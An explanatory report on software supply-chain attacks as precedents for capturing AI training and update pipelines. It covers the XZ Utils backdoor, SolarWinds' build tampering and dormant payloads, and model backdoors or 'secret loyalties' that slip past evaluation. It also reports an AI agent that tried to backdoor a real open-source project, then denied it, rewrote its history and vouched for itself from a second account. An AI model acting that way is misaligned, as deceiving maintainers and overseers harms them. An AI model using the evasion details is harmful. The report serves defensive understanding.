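# Software supply-chain attacks as precedents for capturing the pipelines that train and update AI systems

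## How software and AI models reach the machines that run them

A software supply-chain attack reaches its targets through software, tools or services that they already trust. The attacker corrupts something upstream, and the targets' computers routinely fetch and install the result, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one directly. *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (Paulus, 2025), a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, gives the example of intruders who take over a vendor's update server and slip malicious code into the next update, which goes to all of the vendor's customers, including those with excellent defences.

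AI models reach the machines that run them by a similar route, and some of those machines fly or carry weapons. For example, a police or military force might have 2,000 drones. Ordinary software would run each drone's motors and radio, while an AI model would recognise people and vehicles in the camera picture and choose where the drone flies. On the first of every month, the manufacturer would send the whole fleet a new version of the model.

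The fleet is invented, but its timetable is plausible. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its AI office to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The order covers everything from office assistants to battle management, and the department told staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Update cycles for real drones have shortened too. Taylor (2024) reported that people working on the US Lionfish underwater drone used to pull the software out of the vehicle, mail it to engineers and get it back six months later, but that by 2024 a Pentagon official was speaking of a few days. In 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million contract for software that would let mine-hunting drones learn to spot new mines in days instead of months, according to Tom's Hardware's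 *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. The fleets may also become very large. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wants $50 billion to expand autonomous and robotic systems, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

### From source code to an installed update

Suppose the manufacturer wants to fix a fault in the drone's radio software. Programmers change the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and save it in a shared store that keeps a history of every change. In a careful company, a second programmer reads the change before it goes in. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry specification for securing this chain, gives an example of a real attack for most links. For the source-code store, it gives the attack on PHP, a programming language many websites use, in which an intruder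 broke into the server that held PHP's source code and inserted two malicious changes.

Much of the code in the radio program will come from existing components, known as dependencies, which according to Paulus make up the larger part of many programs. A company can buy a component from another vendor or take a free, open-source one from a public site, usually without knowing who wrote it. Each component has dependencies of its own, and a flaw or malicious code in any of them can end up in the finished product. In the event-stream attack, one of SLSA's examples, the attacker controlled a harmless-looking component and published a malicious version of it without changing the public source code to match.

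Next, a set of computers and scripts called the build system gathers the source code and the dependencies and translates them into the file of machine instructions that the drone will execute. People review source code, but hardly anyone reads the resulting file, so someone who controls the build system can add code that isn't in the source they reviewed. Russian intelligence did this at the software company SolarWinds in 2019–20.

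The manufacturer then attaches a digital signature to the finished file and uploads it to a server. That server and the updating program on each drone form the update channel. Intruders have also broken in at this stage. At Codecov, which makes tools for software developers, an attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the storage from which customers downloaded directly.

The updating program on the drone fetches the file, checks the signature, overwrites the old version and restarts. To do this, it needs permission to replace almost anything on the machine, and where updates are automatic, nobody at the force approves each one. Refusing updates is also risky, because most software contains security flaws, as Paulus points out, and a machine that stops receiving fixes becomes an easier target over time.

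### What a valid signature proves

The check on the drone uses hash functions and key pairs. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to a file that would produce it. A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anybody may have.

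*Understanding Digital Signatures*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains how hashes and key pairs combine to make a digital signature. The signer computes the file's hash and encrypts it with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient decrypts the signature with the public key, computes the file's hash again and compares the two hashes. (Some signature schemes use different arithmetic to the same effect.) If they match, the file has not changed since it was signed, and whoever signed it had access to the private key.

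The recipient still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate provides this information. It is a statement, signed by a trusted body called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given person or company. Checking the authority's signature takes another public key, and this chain of checks ends at a trust anchor, usually a public key installed on the machine beforehand. A drone manufacturer may well install its own key at the factory and do without an outside authority.

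Careful manufacturers protect the private key with procedures. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes a typical routine for firmware, the software built into a device. Developers submit the finished code, and one or more approvers examine it. The signing system signs the code only after confirming that the approvals are in order. It uses a production key, which is probably stored in dedicated hardware. Test versions are signed with a different key, which machines in the field do not accept.

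The drone cannot observe any of this. Its software can verify that this key signed exactly these bits, but not that the bits are benign or that they came from the source code the reviewers read. Cooper and colleagues list several ways malicious code can get a valid signature: an honest mistake, weak controls, an insider, or an intruder in the development or signing systems. A valid signature also does not show that the file is current, so unless the drone compares signed version numbers, an attacker could feed it an old, genuine release with a known flaw.

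### How a model reaches the fleet

The monthly model passes through stages that resemble these, though a different kind of object comes out at the end. A model's behaviour lies in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, trace the route from raw data to running system. Applied to the drone fleet, it looks roughly like this:

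| Stage | What happens for the fleet | Nearest step for ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The manufacturer gathers and labels camera footage, some of it from last month's flights | Writing source code |
| Pre-training | A large developer trains a general model from scratch, and the manufacturer obtains a copy | Taking in a dependency |
| Post-training | The manufacturer trains the copy further on drone footage and on examples of preferred behaviour | Writing source code and building |
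| Evaluation | Testers run the candidate through trials and compare its scores with set thresholds | Review and testing |
| Compression | Engineers store the weights at lower precision so that they fit the drone's chip | The end of the build |
| Signing | The manufacturer signs a list of the model's file hashes | Code signing |
| Release | A server offers the new version to the fleet | Distribution |
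| Loading | Each drone checks the signature and reads the weights into memory | Installation |

All of these stages run on ordinary code. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects of the kind that AI developers combine into a working system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those through all of their own dependencies gives 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Someone who wants to alter a model can therefore start with any attack that works on ordinary software.

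Only a few organisations pre-train models because it is so expensive, so the drone manufacturer would very likely start from somebody else's checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) observes that the people who train a foundation model are generally not the people who deploy it. Public sites that host models give no indication that an uploaded file matches what its makers intended. The fleet's own recordings also go back into training, so anyone who can influence what the drones see, or how contractors label the recordings, has some influence over next month's model.

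Compressing a model can change its answers in close cases, and the compressed file usually has the same name as the original. If testers approved the full-size model and nobody repeated the tests after compression, the deployed model is slightly different from the one that passed.

Signing works for models much as it does for programs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a manifest, a single signed list with a hash for each of the model's files. It advises recipients to check the manifest as late as possible, ideally just before loading the weights into memory, and advises anyone who fine-tunes or compresses the model to sign the new version. The paper notes that a signature does not guarantee performance or robustness. It also warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends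 making the first signature early. A producer can also sign a provenance record, which states what data and process made the model. The signature shows that nobody has altered the record in transit, but the recipient must still trust the producer that the record is accurate.

For ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check that a program was built as claimed. If the build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it from the same inputs and compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering. This check does not work for training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same computers give different weights. Tiny variations in the order of calculation accumulate over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that an attacker who controls the training computers could therefore produce a checkpoint with hidden behaviour and valid records, and that an honest rerun with a different hash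 would not prove tampering. An inspector also cannot read weights as a programmer reads source code. Researchers can test a model's behaviour and have some tools for looking inside it, so Google's (2025) description of models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" is a little strong, but tests mostly find what the testers thought to try.

### Capture, and what an intruder could do with it

Capturing a pipeline means gaining the power to decide what the receiving machines run, without their owners' knowledge or consent. By contrast, a thief who steals one drone operator's login can give only the orders that operator could give, and only to the drones that operator flies, perhaps a dozen of the force's 2,000. Colleagues may notice aircraft heading the wrong way, and changing the password locks the thief out. Someone who has captured the pipeline does not need an operator's password. The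 altered model reaches every drone by the approved route, with a valid signature, and resetting every login in the force does not remove it.

Capture can also be partial or brief. Many large weapons platforms still have few network connections, which Paulus considers some protection. Drones in storage miss the update, and a cautious force tests each model on a few aircraft first. Monthly updates give an attacker twelve chances a year, but a clean model in June replaces a corrupted one from May unless the attacker still controls the pipeline or has corrupted something the June model inherits, such as the training data or the starting checkpoint. The attacker may not need to alter a model file at all. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in online services, a change of settings is enough to switch users to a different version of a model. If the drone fleet's server worked the same way, whoever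 controlled its settings could send out a genuine, properly signed model that was wrong for the job.

An attacker who reaches a machine can spy on it, disable it or command it, and this choice matters as much as the number of machines reached. Spying means copying information while the machine keeps working as before, as the SolarWinds intruders did at the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Disabling means stopping the machine. In February 2022, on the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian military intelligence used an automatic update to overwrite the memory of satellite modems, presumably to cut off the Ukrainian army. Commanding means making a working machine do what the attacker wants. Paulus's survey of known military incidents found espionage, sabotage and disruption, but no case of attackers taking command of weapons through the software supply chain.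 She assumes that some incidents have never become public.

The gap between spying on or disabling machines and commanding them is arguably small, because all three can start from the same access. An update that fills a modem's memory with junk could in principle fill it with working code. Someone planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a component of many Linux systems. According to Paulus, it would have let its makers seize control of most of the world's servers if nobody had noticed it in time.

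Writing junk is easy, but commanding a drone is harder. An attacker has to keep it flying and passing its owners' tests, then get an order or a trigger to it at the right moment, perhaps months later. Throughout that time, the owners can still ground the fleet. Being able to run programs on a server falls far short of this level of control.

AI models could make it easier for an attacker who compromises an update to command the machine that receives it. A drone's model can already fly and tell one vehicle from another, so an attacker might need to change only whose interests it serves, by planting what researchers call a secret loyalty. The secret loyalty would still have to survive testing and the model's replacement the following month. Attackers have already used trusted updates to spy on their targets and disable machines. Do those attacks show that they could use updates to command machines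 too?

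## Becoming a trusted contributor: the XZ Utils backdoor

The XZ Utils backdoor, discovered in March 2024, is one of the closest precedents for using an update to control machines. Someone using the name Jia Tan offered to help the understaffed open-source project, did useful work on it for two years, and so gained the right to publish its releases without needing to break into anything.

XZ Utils is a set of programs for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. He then maintained the project almost alone and without pay, deciding on every change and publishing every new version.

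### From first patch to release rights

Jia Tan sent the project a first patch, or proposed change, on 29 October 2021, adding a small settings file for text editors. The patches that followed look harmless even in hindsight, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) by the programmer Russ Cox. In Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, the security company Kaspersky counted more than 500 patches by the same account across several projects, so anyone who looked up the name would have found a productive volunteer.

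In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. Kumar asked why Jia Tan couldn't put the patches in directly. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

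Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that, for those users who had Proton Mail accounts, the encryption keys were created on the day of their first posts or a few days earlier. This is weaker evidence, since a user can create new keys for an old account. In the project's records, Przymus and Durieux (2025), *Wolves in the Repository*, found eight new names on the mailing list in this phase, six of which were active only then.

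By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could directly change the project's public code repository. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to 18 March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux put it three months earlier. Jia Tan then took over several places where problems might have been noticed. From March 2023, Google's bug-finding service for open-source programs sent its reports on XZ to Jia Tan. In July, Jia Tan disabled a feature that the backdoor would later need, but only in Google's tests. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to pages no one else controlled. Most of the account's work over these years was documentation and translation, which few people check closely. Przymus and Durieux count only eight commits (saved changes) that contained malicious code.

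The attack itself took five weeks. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the hidden program to the repository, and a day later released version 5.6.0. Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, added it to its development branch on 26 February, and Jia Tan was soon emailing a developer at Fedora, another distribution, to get it included there too. When the new version caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory, Jia Tan published a misleading fix, then quietly repaired the backdoor and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Later that month an account named Hans Jansen, whose only earlier contribution to XZ was one feature in 2023, asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Other unknown accounts supported the request, and Debian adopted the new version on 27 March.

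Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor the next day. He had noticed that logins to his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a login attempt that used to fail after 0.299 seconds now took 0.807 seconds. He traced the delay to liblzma, the library that XZ Utils provides to other programs, and privately warned Debian and other distributors on 28 March. Debian withdrew the new version that day, and Freund published his findings on 29 March.

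### How a compression tool got into the login software

Jia Tan disguised the malicious program as test data. A compression library needs odd and damaged files to check that it can handle them. The notes in XZ's test folder had long described many of these files as handmade, with no better source than the files themselves, so nobody expected to be able to read them. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) adds that developers expect the compiling step to use only source code and the testing step to use only test files. A reviewer would therefore have little reason to look for parts of the finished program among the tests. Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files.

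The script that started the extraction was not in the public repository. Linux distributions often build a program from a release archive, which the maintainer prepares and uploads. These archives normally contain a few generated files that the repository lacks. Jia Tan's archive included an altered copy of a common build script. If someone was building a Debian or Red Hat style package for Linux on ordinary 64-bit PC processors, the script unpacked the hidden program from the test files and linked it into liblzma. Otherwise it did nothing, which probably made the problem harder to reproduce.

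The target was sshd, the OpenSSH server program that administrators use to log in to distant machines. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services on many Linux systems. Systemd's library used liblzma, so code from a compression tool ran inside the login program, and a review of OpenSSH's own code would not have found the backdoor. *The xz attack shell script*, also by Cox, explains that the backdoor ran very early in start-up, before the system made the table of function addresses read-only, and substituted its own code for the function that checks one type of login key. A feature that Hans Jansen had contributed, supposedly to make XZ faster, made this possible.

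### A backdoor that only one party could use

The backdoor contained a public key, which its makers hid by scattering its bits through the machine instructions. According to Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, when somebody connected, the backdoor looked for a command packed inside their login key and used the hidden public key to check the command's signature. Only the holder of the matching private key could produce a valid signature, and for everyone else the login went ahead as normal. A drone checks a software update in the same way, but here the check confirmed that the command came from the intruder.

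The signature also covered a hash of the target server's key, so a researcher who recorded a command sent to one server could not reuse it on another. With a valid command, the private key's owner could log in with any password or run any program as administrator, and the backdoor would keep the intrusion out of the server's logs.

The lock kept the servers working without drawing attention, and let only one party decide which of them to use and when. If the backdoor had been open to everyone, criminals and rival governments would have used it as soon as they found it, and the resulting break-ins would have drawn attention to it. An attacker seeking command of machines would therefore want such a lock, while one who wanted only general damage would not need it. In the drone fleet, a similar lock would let the force's technicians find the backdoor by taking apart a grounded drone, but would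 prevent them from using it to regain control of the aircraft still in the air.

The design does not prove that command was the aim, because a spy, or a criminal planning to sell access, would also want to keep others out. The purpose remains a guess while the operator is unknown, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that the operator may never be identified. Przymus and Durieux know of no use of the backdoor. It required a network connection to the machine's login service, which a drone in flight may not offer.

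Securelist considers three explanations of who Jia Tan was: a small team, one person running several identities, or a genuine volunteer whom others manipulated early in 2024. The malicious changes came at hours when Jia Tan did not usually work, which could mean that a second person used the account, someone was in a hurry, or a team had divided the work. The genuine volunteer seems the least likely explanation, because Jia Tan already had invented supporters in 2022. But it would trouble an employer most, because a background check at the start would have found nothing wrong.

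### Inspection or luck

Molly, a system administrator at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Intercept that Freund could find the backdoor before it shipped only because the project was open. Przymus and Durieux call the discovery lucky, and Mastronardi credits "a chain of luck and hard-won instinct".

The backdoor was detected mostly by luck. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, found it because he noticed a delay, not because he was reviewing XZ's code. A user of closed software could have noticed such a delay too. By then, the disguised files had been in the public repository for 34 days. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), no other maintainer reviewed the backdoored version before Jia Tan published it. Red Hat's testers saw memory errors at the backdoor's entry point in early March, but Jia Tan deflected suspicion with a false explanation.

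The project's openness helped Freund once he became suspicious. He could compare the release archive with the repository, follow the script to the test files and publish his findings for others to check. With a closed product, he would probably have reported slow logins to the vendor and waited.

The attackers were also unlucky. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma, purely to reduce its dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. The change would have defeated the attack once the distributions adopted it. Cox mentions speculation that this hurried the attackers. If so, haste may also explain why their code was slow enough to notice. The backdoor Freund found was mostly in pre-release systems, but one that ran faster might well have reached the stable versions that most servers run. Paulus's estimate that the backdoor could have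 opened most of the world's servers assumes that it would have stayed hidden until those servers upgraded.

AI reviewers may reduce the dependence on luck. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the compiled code of version 5.6.0 with that of an earlier version. Of the 79 functions compared, GPT-5 ranked the relevant malicious ones among the five most suspicious, and it judged the update malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini also ranked them in its top five, but called the update benign when it worked from its own summaries. The result is encouraging, though GPT-5 may have been trained on accounts of the XZ attack, and a new backdoor would be a harder test. Both reviewers and attackers now have access to much stronger models.

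### How many projects depend on one person

XZ had a single maintainer until 2022, as is typical of open-source projects. Open Source Security (2025), a blog, examined a catalogue of 11.8 million such projects and found that about 7 million have one maintainer. The catalogue gives no number for another 4 million. Most of these projects matter to few people, but many popular ones also have one maintainer. On npm, the main public store of JavaScript components, this is true of about half of the 13,000 packages with over a million downloads a month. Adding a second maintainer does not necessarily make a project safer, since the one XZ added in 2022 was the attacker.

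Overworked maintainers have often been glad to hand over control. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* quotes Dominic Tarr, who gave a stranger control of event-stream, the component in the npm attack described earlier. The stranger seemed to be trying to help, and sharing publishing rights with contributors was a common custom. Debian, by contrast, requires its developers to find a mentor and to meet in person somebody who can vouch for their identity. The backdoor still reached Debian's development branch, because these checks cover Debian's developers and not the people who write the thousands of programs they package.

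Similar approaches to other projects came to light within weeks. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, had received a series of emails under different names asking it to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in one project and to make the sender a maintainer. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, report that the foundation gave none of the senders access and that its team saw a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects hosted elsewhere. Whether the senders meant to plant anything is unknown.

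Most attackers choose quicker routes than working steadily for two years to gain access to one project. Willison (2025) summarised one maintainer's survey of open-source compromises in 2024 and 2025. Three resulted from handing control to an untrustworthy person, while phishing and stolen credentials led to about five each.

AI could reduce the effort such an attack takes. In summer 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that was supposed to break into a simulated company network. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project offered a way in, and spent 34 hours trying to slip malicious code into it. The agent packaged the code with a working bug fix. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the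 agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second account to vouch for the first. The maintainer rejected the contribution. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and disabled some safety filters.

This agent used several of Jia Tan's methods but skipped the years of useful work, and it failed because somebody read what it had submitted. An agent that began with a year of corrections and translations would be harder to reject. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan already used automatic tools for such work, and they expect language models to reduce the effort it takes. One operator could then cultivate hundreds of projects at once and attack any that accepted its help.

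### What earned trust would buy in AI development

The nearest equivalent of XZ in AI is a small open-source library that developers use in training. An attacker could volunteer patiently on any neglected package among the thousands that Cesarano and Monperrus counted, and try to become a maintainer. If they succeeded, their code would run on the training computers of every developer that installed the next version, perhaps including the supplier of the drone fleet's starting model. It could copy or change the weights. Reviewers could catch much of this by reading each change, comparing release archives with repositories and asking why a binary file is there. But AI libraries also contain unreadable files for innocent reasons, such as small sample models for testing.

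Kumar and Ens's tactics would fail inside an AI developer, because the company knows who works for it and can require a second person to approve every change. An insider with a real name and a good record could still mount a long, patient attack, which Przymus and Durieux think would be hard to detect in commercial settings too. Executives and officials are also insiders, and they start with more power than any engineer could earn. Over two years, an engineer at the drone manufacturer might come to run the evaluation tests, much as Jia Tan came to receive the bug reports, and could then leave out the one test that a corrupted model would fail. Outsiders would be little help in detecting this. At a meeting of government security specialists recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants pointed out that users of closed software have to trust the vendor, whereas users of open-source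 software can trust the code and the process that delivered it.

Work at a data-labelling firm is plentiful and dull, much like Jia Tan's translations. A new labeller who marked ambulances as military trucks would affect only a few pictures, and a firm that shows each picture to several people would notice the disagreement. A trusted senior labeller who wrote the instructions and the reference answers could do far more damage. Honest colleagues would all make the same mistake, and because they agreed with one another, the firm's quality scores would look excellent. To catch this, someone outside the team would have to label a sample independently and compare the results.

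Even a reviewer who finds the error may not recognise it as an attack. Participants at an industry meeting, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), said that reviewers can only infer the intent behind a change from its outcome, and that malice is hard to tell from an ordinary bug. Jia Tan's changes to XZ included a small typo in a build check, so the build always left out a security feature. Collin is listed as the committer of that change and may simply have missed the typo. A wrong label or a badly chosen setting in AI training would look just as much like an honest mistake.

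A corrupted model would also lack the delay that exposed the XZ backdoor, which slowed logins by adding work to sshd's start-up. Changing a model's weights need not add any work, because the drone's chip does the same number of multiplications whatever the weights are. An engineer as alert as Freund would therefore have to catch the model misbehaving.

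## Tampering with the build: SolarWinds and compromised compilers

The Russian intelligence officers who broke into SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, tampered with the computers that turned the company's source code into finished programs. SolarWinds then signed the officers' backdoor and sent it to customers as part of its own product. Unlike Jia Tan, who had to publish changes where other people could, in principle, read them, the officers submitted nothing for review.

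The product was Orion, which large organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. CISA's alert on the attack, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, notes that administrators commonly give Orion far-reaching privileges so that it can see everything it monitors. An attacker who controlled Orion therefore already had much of the access that intruders ordinarily have to work for.

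### Access and a trial run

Nobody has established how the intruders first got in. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a trick such as a phishing email. The company found that the intruders had stolen credentials and moved around its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, also dates the breach to as early as January 2019, but its source for the date is SolarWinds' chief executive. The company's first timeline, in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, began in September 2019, so investigators initially missed about eight months of the intrusion.

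The intruders seem to have spent this time studying Orion's source code. SolarWinds believes they moved files containing it, and the backdoor they later wrote imitates it closely. The security company ReversingLabs found functions in the backdoor that had the same names as real functions elsewhere in Orion and did similar work.

ReversingLabs found that the version of Orion compiled in October 2019 contained an empty class, a labelled container for code with no code inside, which the intruders had added. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021), Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, described this as a dry run. The intruders could learn from it whether something they added on the build server would appear in a signed release. The empty class did appear, and they later put the backdoor in it. The test carried little risk, because a programmer who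 noticed an empty class would probably have taken it for a colleague's unfinished work.

### How SUNSPOT swapped one file

The program that inserted the real backdoor is known as SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that SolarWinds hired, concludes that the intruders probably compiled it on 20 February 2020. They set it to start whenever the build server started, and it then worked as follows:

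1. Once a second, SUNSPOT searched the list of running programs for MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that runs the compiler.
2. When it found MsBuild, it read from the tool's memory which product the tool was building. If the product was not Orion, SUNSPOT did nothing.
3. For Orion, it computed the hash of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared it with the value its makers expected. It also checked the hash of the replacement file it carried. If either hash was wrong, it left the build alone.
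4. It saved a copy of the original file and put the replacement, which contained the backdoor, in its place before the compiler read it.
5. The compiler translated the altered file along with the rest of Orion.
6. When MsBuild had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the copy.

The hash checks protected the intruders against a failed build. If SolarWinds' programmers had rewritten InventoryManager.cs, an outdated replacement might have been incompatible with the rest of the program and stopped the build with an error. Somebody would then have investigated the build server.

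The intruders took other precautions for the same reason. Compilers print warnings about untidy code, so the replacement file switched warnings off around the added lines. The operators could also signal SUNSPOT to quit, and it would finish any swap in progress first. Killing it midway might have left a half-altered file behind.

SUNSPOT worked against only one product, since it looked for one project and one version of one file, but the method is more general. SolarWinds warned that its build process was common throughout the industry, and Mandia told the senators that changing the build instead of the source made the attack "more portable".

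### Why source review and signature checks both passed

SolarWinds' investigation found that the intruders left the source code repository unchanged and altered a file only in the build server's working copy, only while a build was running. A reviewer could therefore have read all of Orion's source in the repository, or opened the file on the build server before or after a build, and found nothing wrong.

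The signature was valid because SolarWinds' own system made it. ReversingLabs compared the timestamps in the first backdoored library, dated 24 March 2020, and found that SolarWinds had signed it within a minute of compiling it. The intruders only had to alter the file before it reached the signing system, without stealing a signing key, because the system could not detect that the library differed from the source in the repository.

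The signature check therefore passed on every customer's machine. A drone manufacturer that reviewed every change and guarded its private key could still send 2,000 aircraft a corrupted update in the same way.

ReversingLabs correctly concluded that the malicious code must have been in the source when the compiler read it, because a minute was too short for someone to replace the finished library and forge matching timestamps. But outsiders could not tell from the finished files whether the intruders had changed the repository or only the build server's copy. Investigators had to examine the build server to find out.

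### What the backdoor did on customers' machines

Customers' own administrators installed the backdoor, known as SUNBURST, with Orion updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that the backdoor then did nothing for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days. A customer who tried the update on a spare machine for a week would have seen Orion work normally. The same delay would let a backdoor pass the tests of a drone force that flew each new version on five aircraft for ten days before installing it on the rest.

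After the delay, SUNBURST looked for security tools. If certain ones were running, it stopped and tried again later, and it disabled some others. It also checked that the machine belonged to an organisation's network. Then it looked up the internet address of a subdomain under a domain that the intruders controlled. The subdomain contained the victim's network name in encoded form, so the intruders could see which organisation had installed the backdoor and decide whether they were interested.

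If the reply to this lookup contained certain addresses, SUNBURST shut down permanently. A different kind of reply directed it to a second server, which could send it commands to list, write or delete files, start or stop programs, or restart the machine. SUNBURST disguised this traffic as Orion's own usage reports.

The XZ backdoor ran only commands signed with one private key, but anyone who controlled SUNBURST's domain could shut SUNBURST down. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy did so by making the domain return one of the IP addresses that triggered a shutdown. According to CISA, this was in place by 15 December 2020. It did not remove the intruders from networks where they already had another way in. It also would not help against a corrupted drone model that responded to something in the camera picture, because such a model would not need to contact a domain.

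### From 18,000 customers to about a hundred

The figure most often quoted for the attack, 18,000, is an estimate of how many customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds reported up to 18,000, and GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* gives nearly 18,000, citing the company's estimate. Some of these customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not reach its operators. Of the rest, only a very small proportion had any contact with the second server. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST.

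SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a low number, and it based its estimate on a sample of lookup records. But official figures are of the same order. Anne Neuberger, the White House's top cybersecurity official, counted at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). According to Mandia, Microsoft could identify about 60 victim organisations from its cloud services.

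The White House's count of a hundred companies may include some that never received the backdoor. CISA found that the same intruders had entered some networks by guessing passwords or using badly protected administrator accounts, and that some apparent victims did not use Orion.

The number of agencies is more certain. In March 2021 a senior official quoted in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021) referred to "the nine compromised agencies" and said that most had completed an independent review to confirm that the intruders were gone. The intruders installed a program called Teardrop when they wanted to go further into a network. According to the news site Krebs on Security (2021), investigators found it on networks belonging to the departments of Commerce, Energy, the Treasury and Justice, and to the administrative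 office of the federal courts.

In Mandia's account, the intruders first stole the keys and tokens that let employees log in, so they could move around as if they were staff. They then read the emails and documents of particular people. Their next steps varied by victim, but they often took source code or other software. GAO describes the main purpose as espionage.

The SolarWinds intruders used their access to spy, but they also had the means to disable systems. Their program could delete files and restart machines, which can cause a great deal of disruption, particularly on a server that manages an organisation's network. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing, said that the intruders could have carried out far more destructive operations if they had wanted to. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, agreed that such an operation could have caused chaos, but added that everything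 known so far pointed to intelligence gathering.

The small number of victims probably reflects the intruders' caution and the labour involved more than any technical limit. Mandia thought they cared more about staying hidden than about completing their mission, and each extra victim raised the risk of discovery. They also had to work through each network by hand, using separate internet addresses for each victim. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that his company estimated at least 1,000 engineers were involved, though this was an outsider's guess.

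A drone fleet would differ on the second point. Orion's customers had thousands of different networks, and a spy had to learn each one. The 2,000 drones would all be alike, so an attacker who had worked out how to command one would need little more work to command the rest.

### How FireEye found it

The first backdoored library went undetected for more than eight months after it was signed. The intruders removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, and for the next six months the company kept investigating ordinary flaws in Orion without noticing the tampering.

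SolarWinds had at least one good opportunity to discover SUNBURST. It later identified two customer support requests that may have been related to the malware. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause.

FireEye found the backdoor because the intruders broke into FireEye. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) describes a security alert in late November 2020 that showed an employee's account registering a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered a second phone.

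Over 100 FireEye employees then worked almost around the clock to find out how the intruder had entered. On 8 December the company announced that a state had probably attacked it, but it still didn't know how. The earliest trace of the intruder was on a server running Orion. After exhausting their other leads, the investigators took that software apart. Mandia told the Senate committee that the update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and that his staff had to deal with over a million lines of machine-level code. They found the backdoor and told SolarWinds on 12 December.

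Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor by investigating a half-second delay, and FireEye found SUNBURST by investigating an unfamiliar phone. Most people would have ignored such small oddities. FireEye also had the advantage of being in the business of investigating break-ins. According to Mandia, most of the other victims did not know they had been breached until the police or a company such as FireEye told them.

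The alert concerned something the intruders did after using the update to get in. Spies have to log in, search and copy, and each step can leave traces. An attacker who only wanted to control a machine later could leave the backdoor idle until then, which would give investigators much less to notice.

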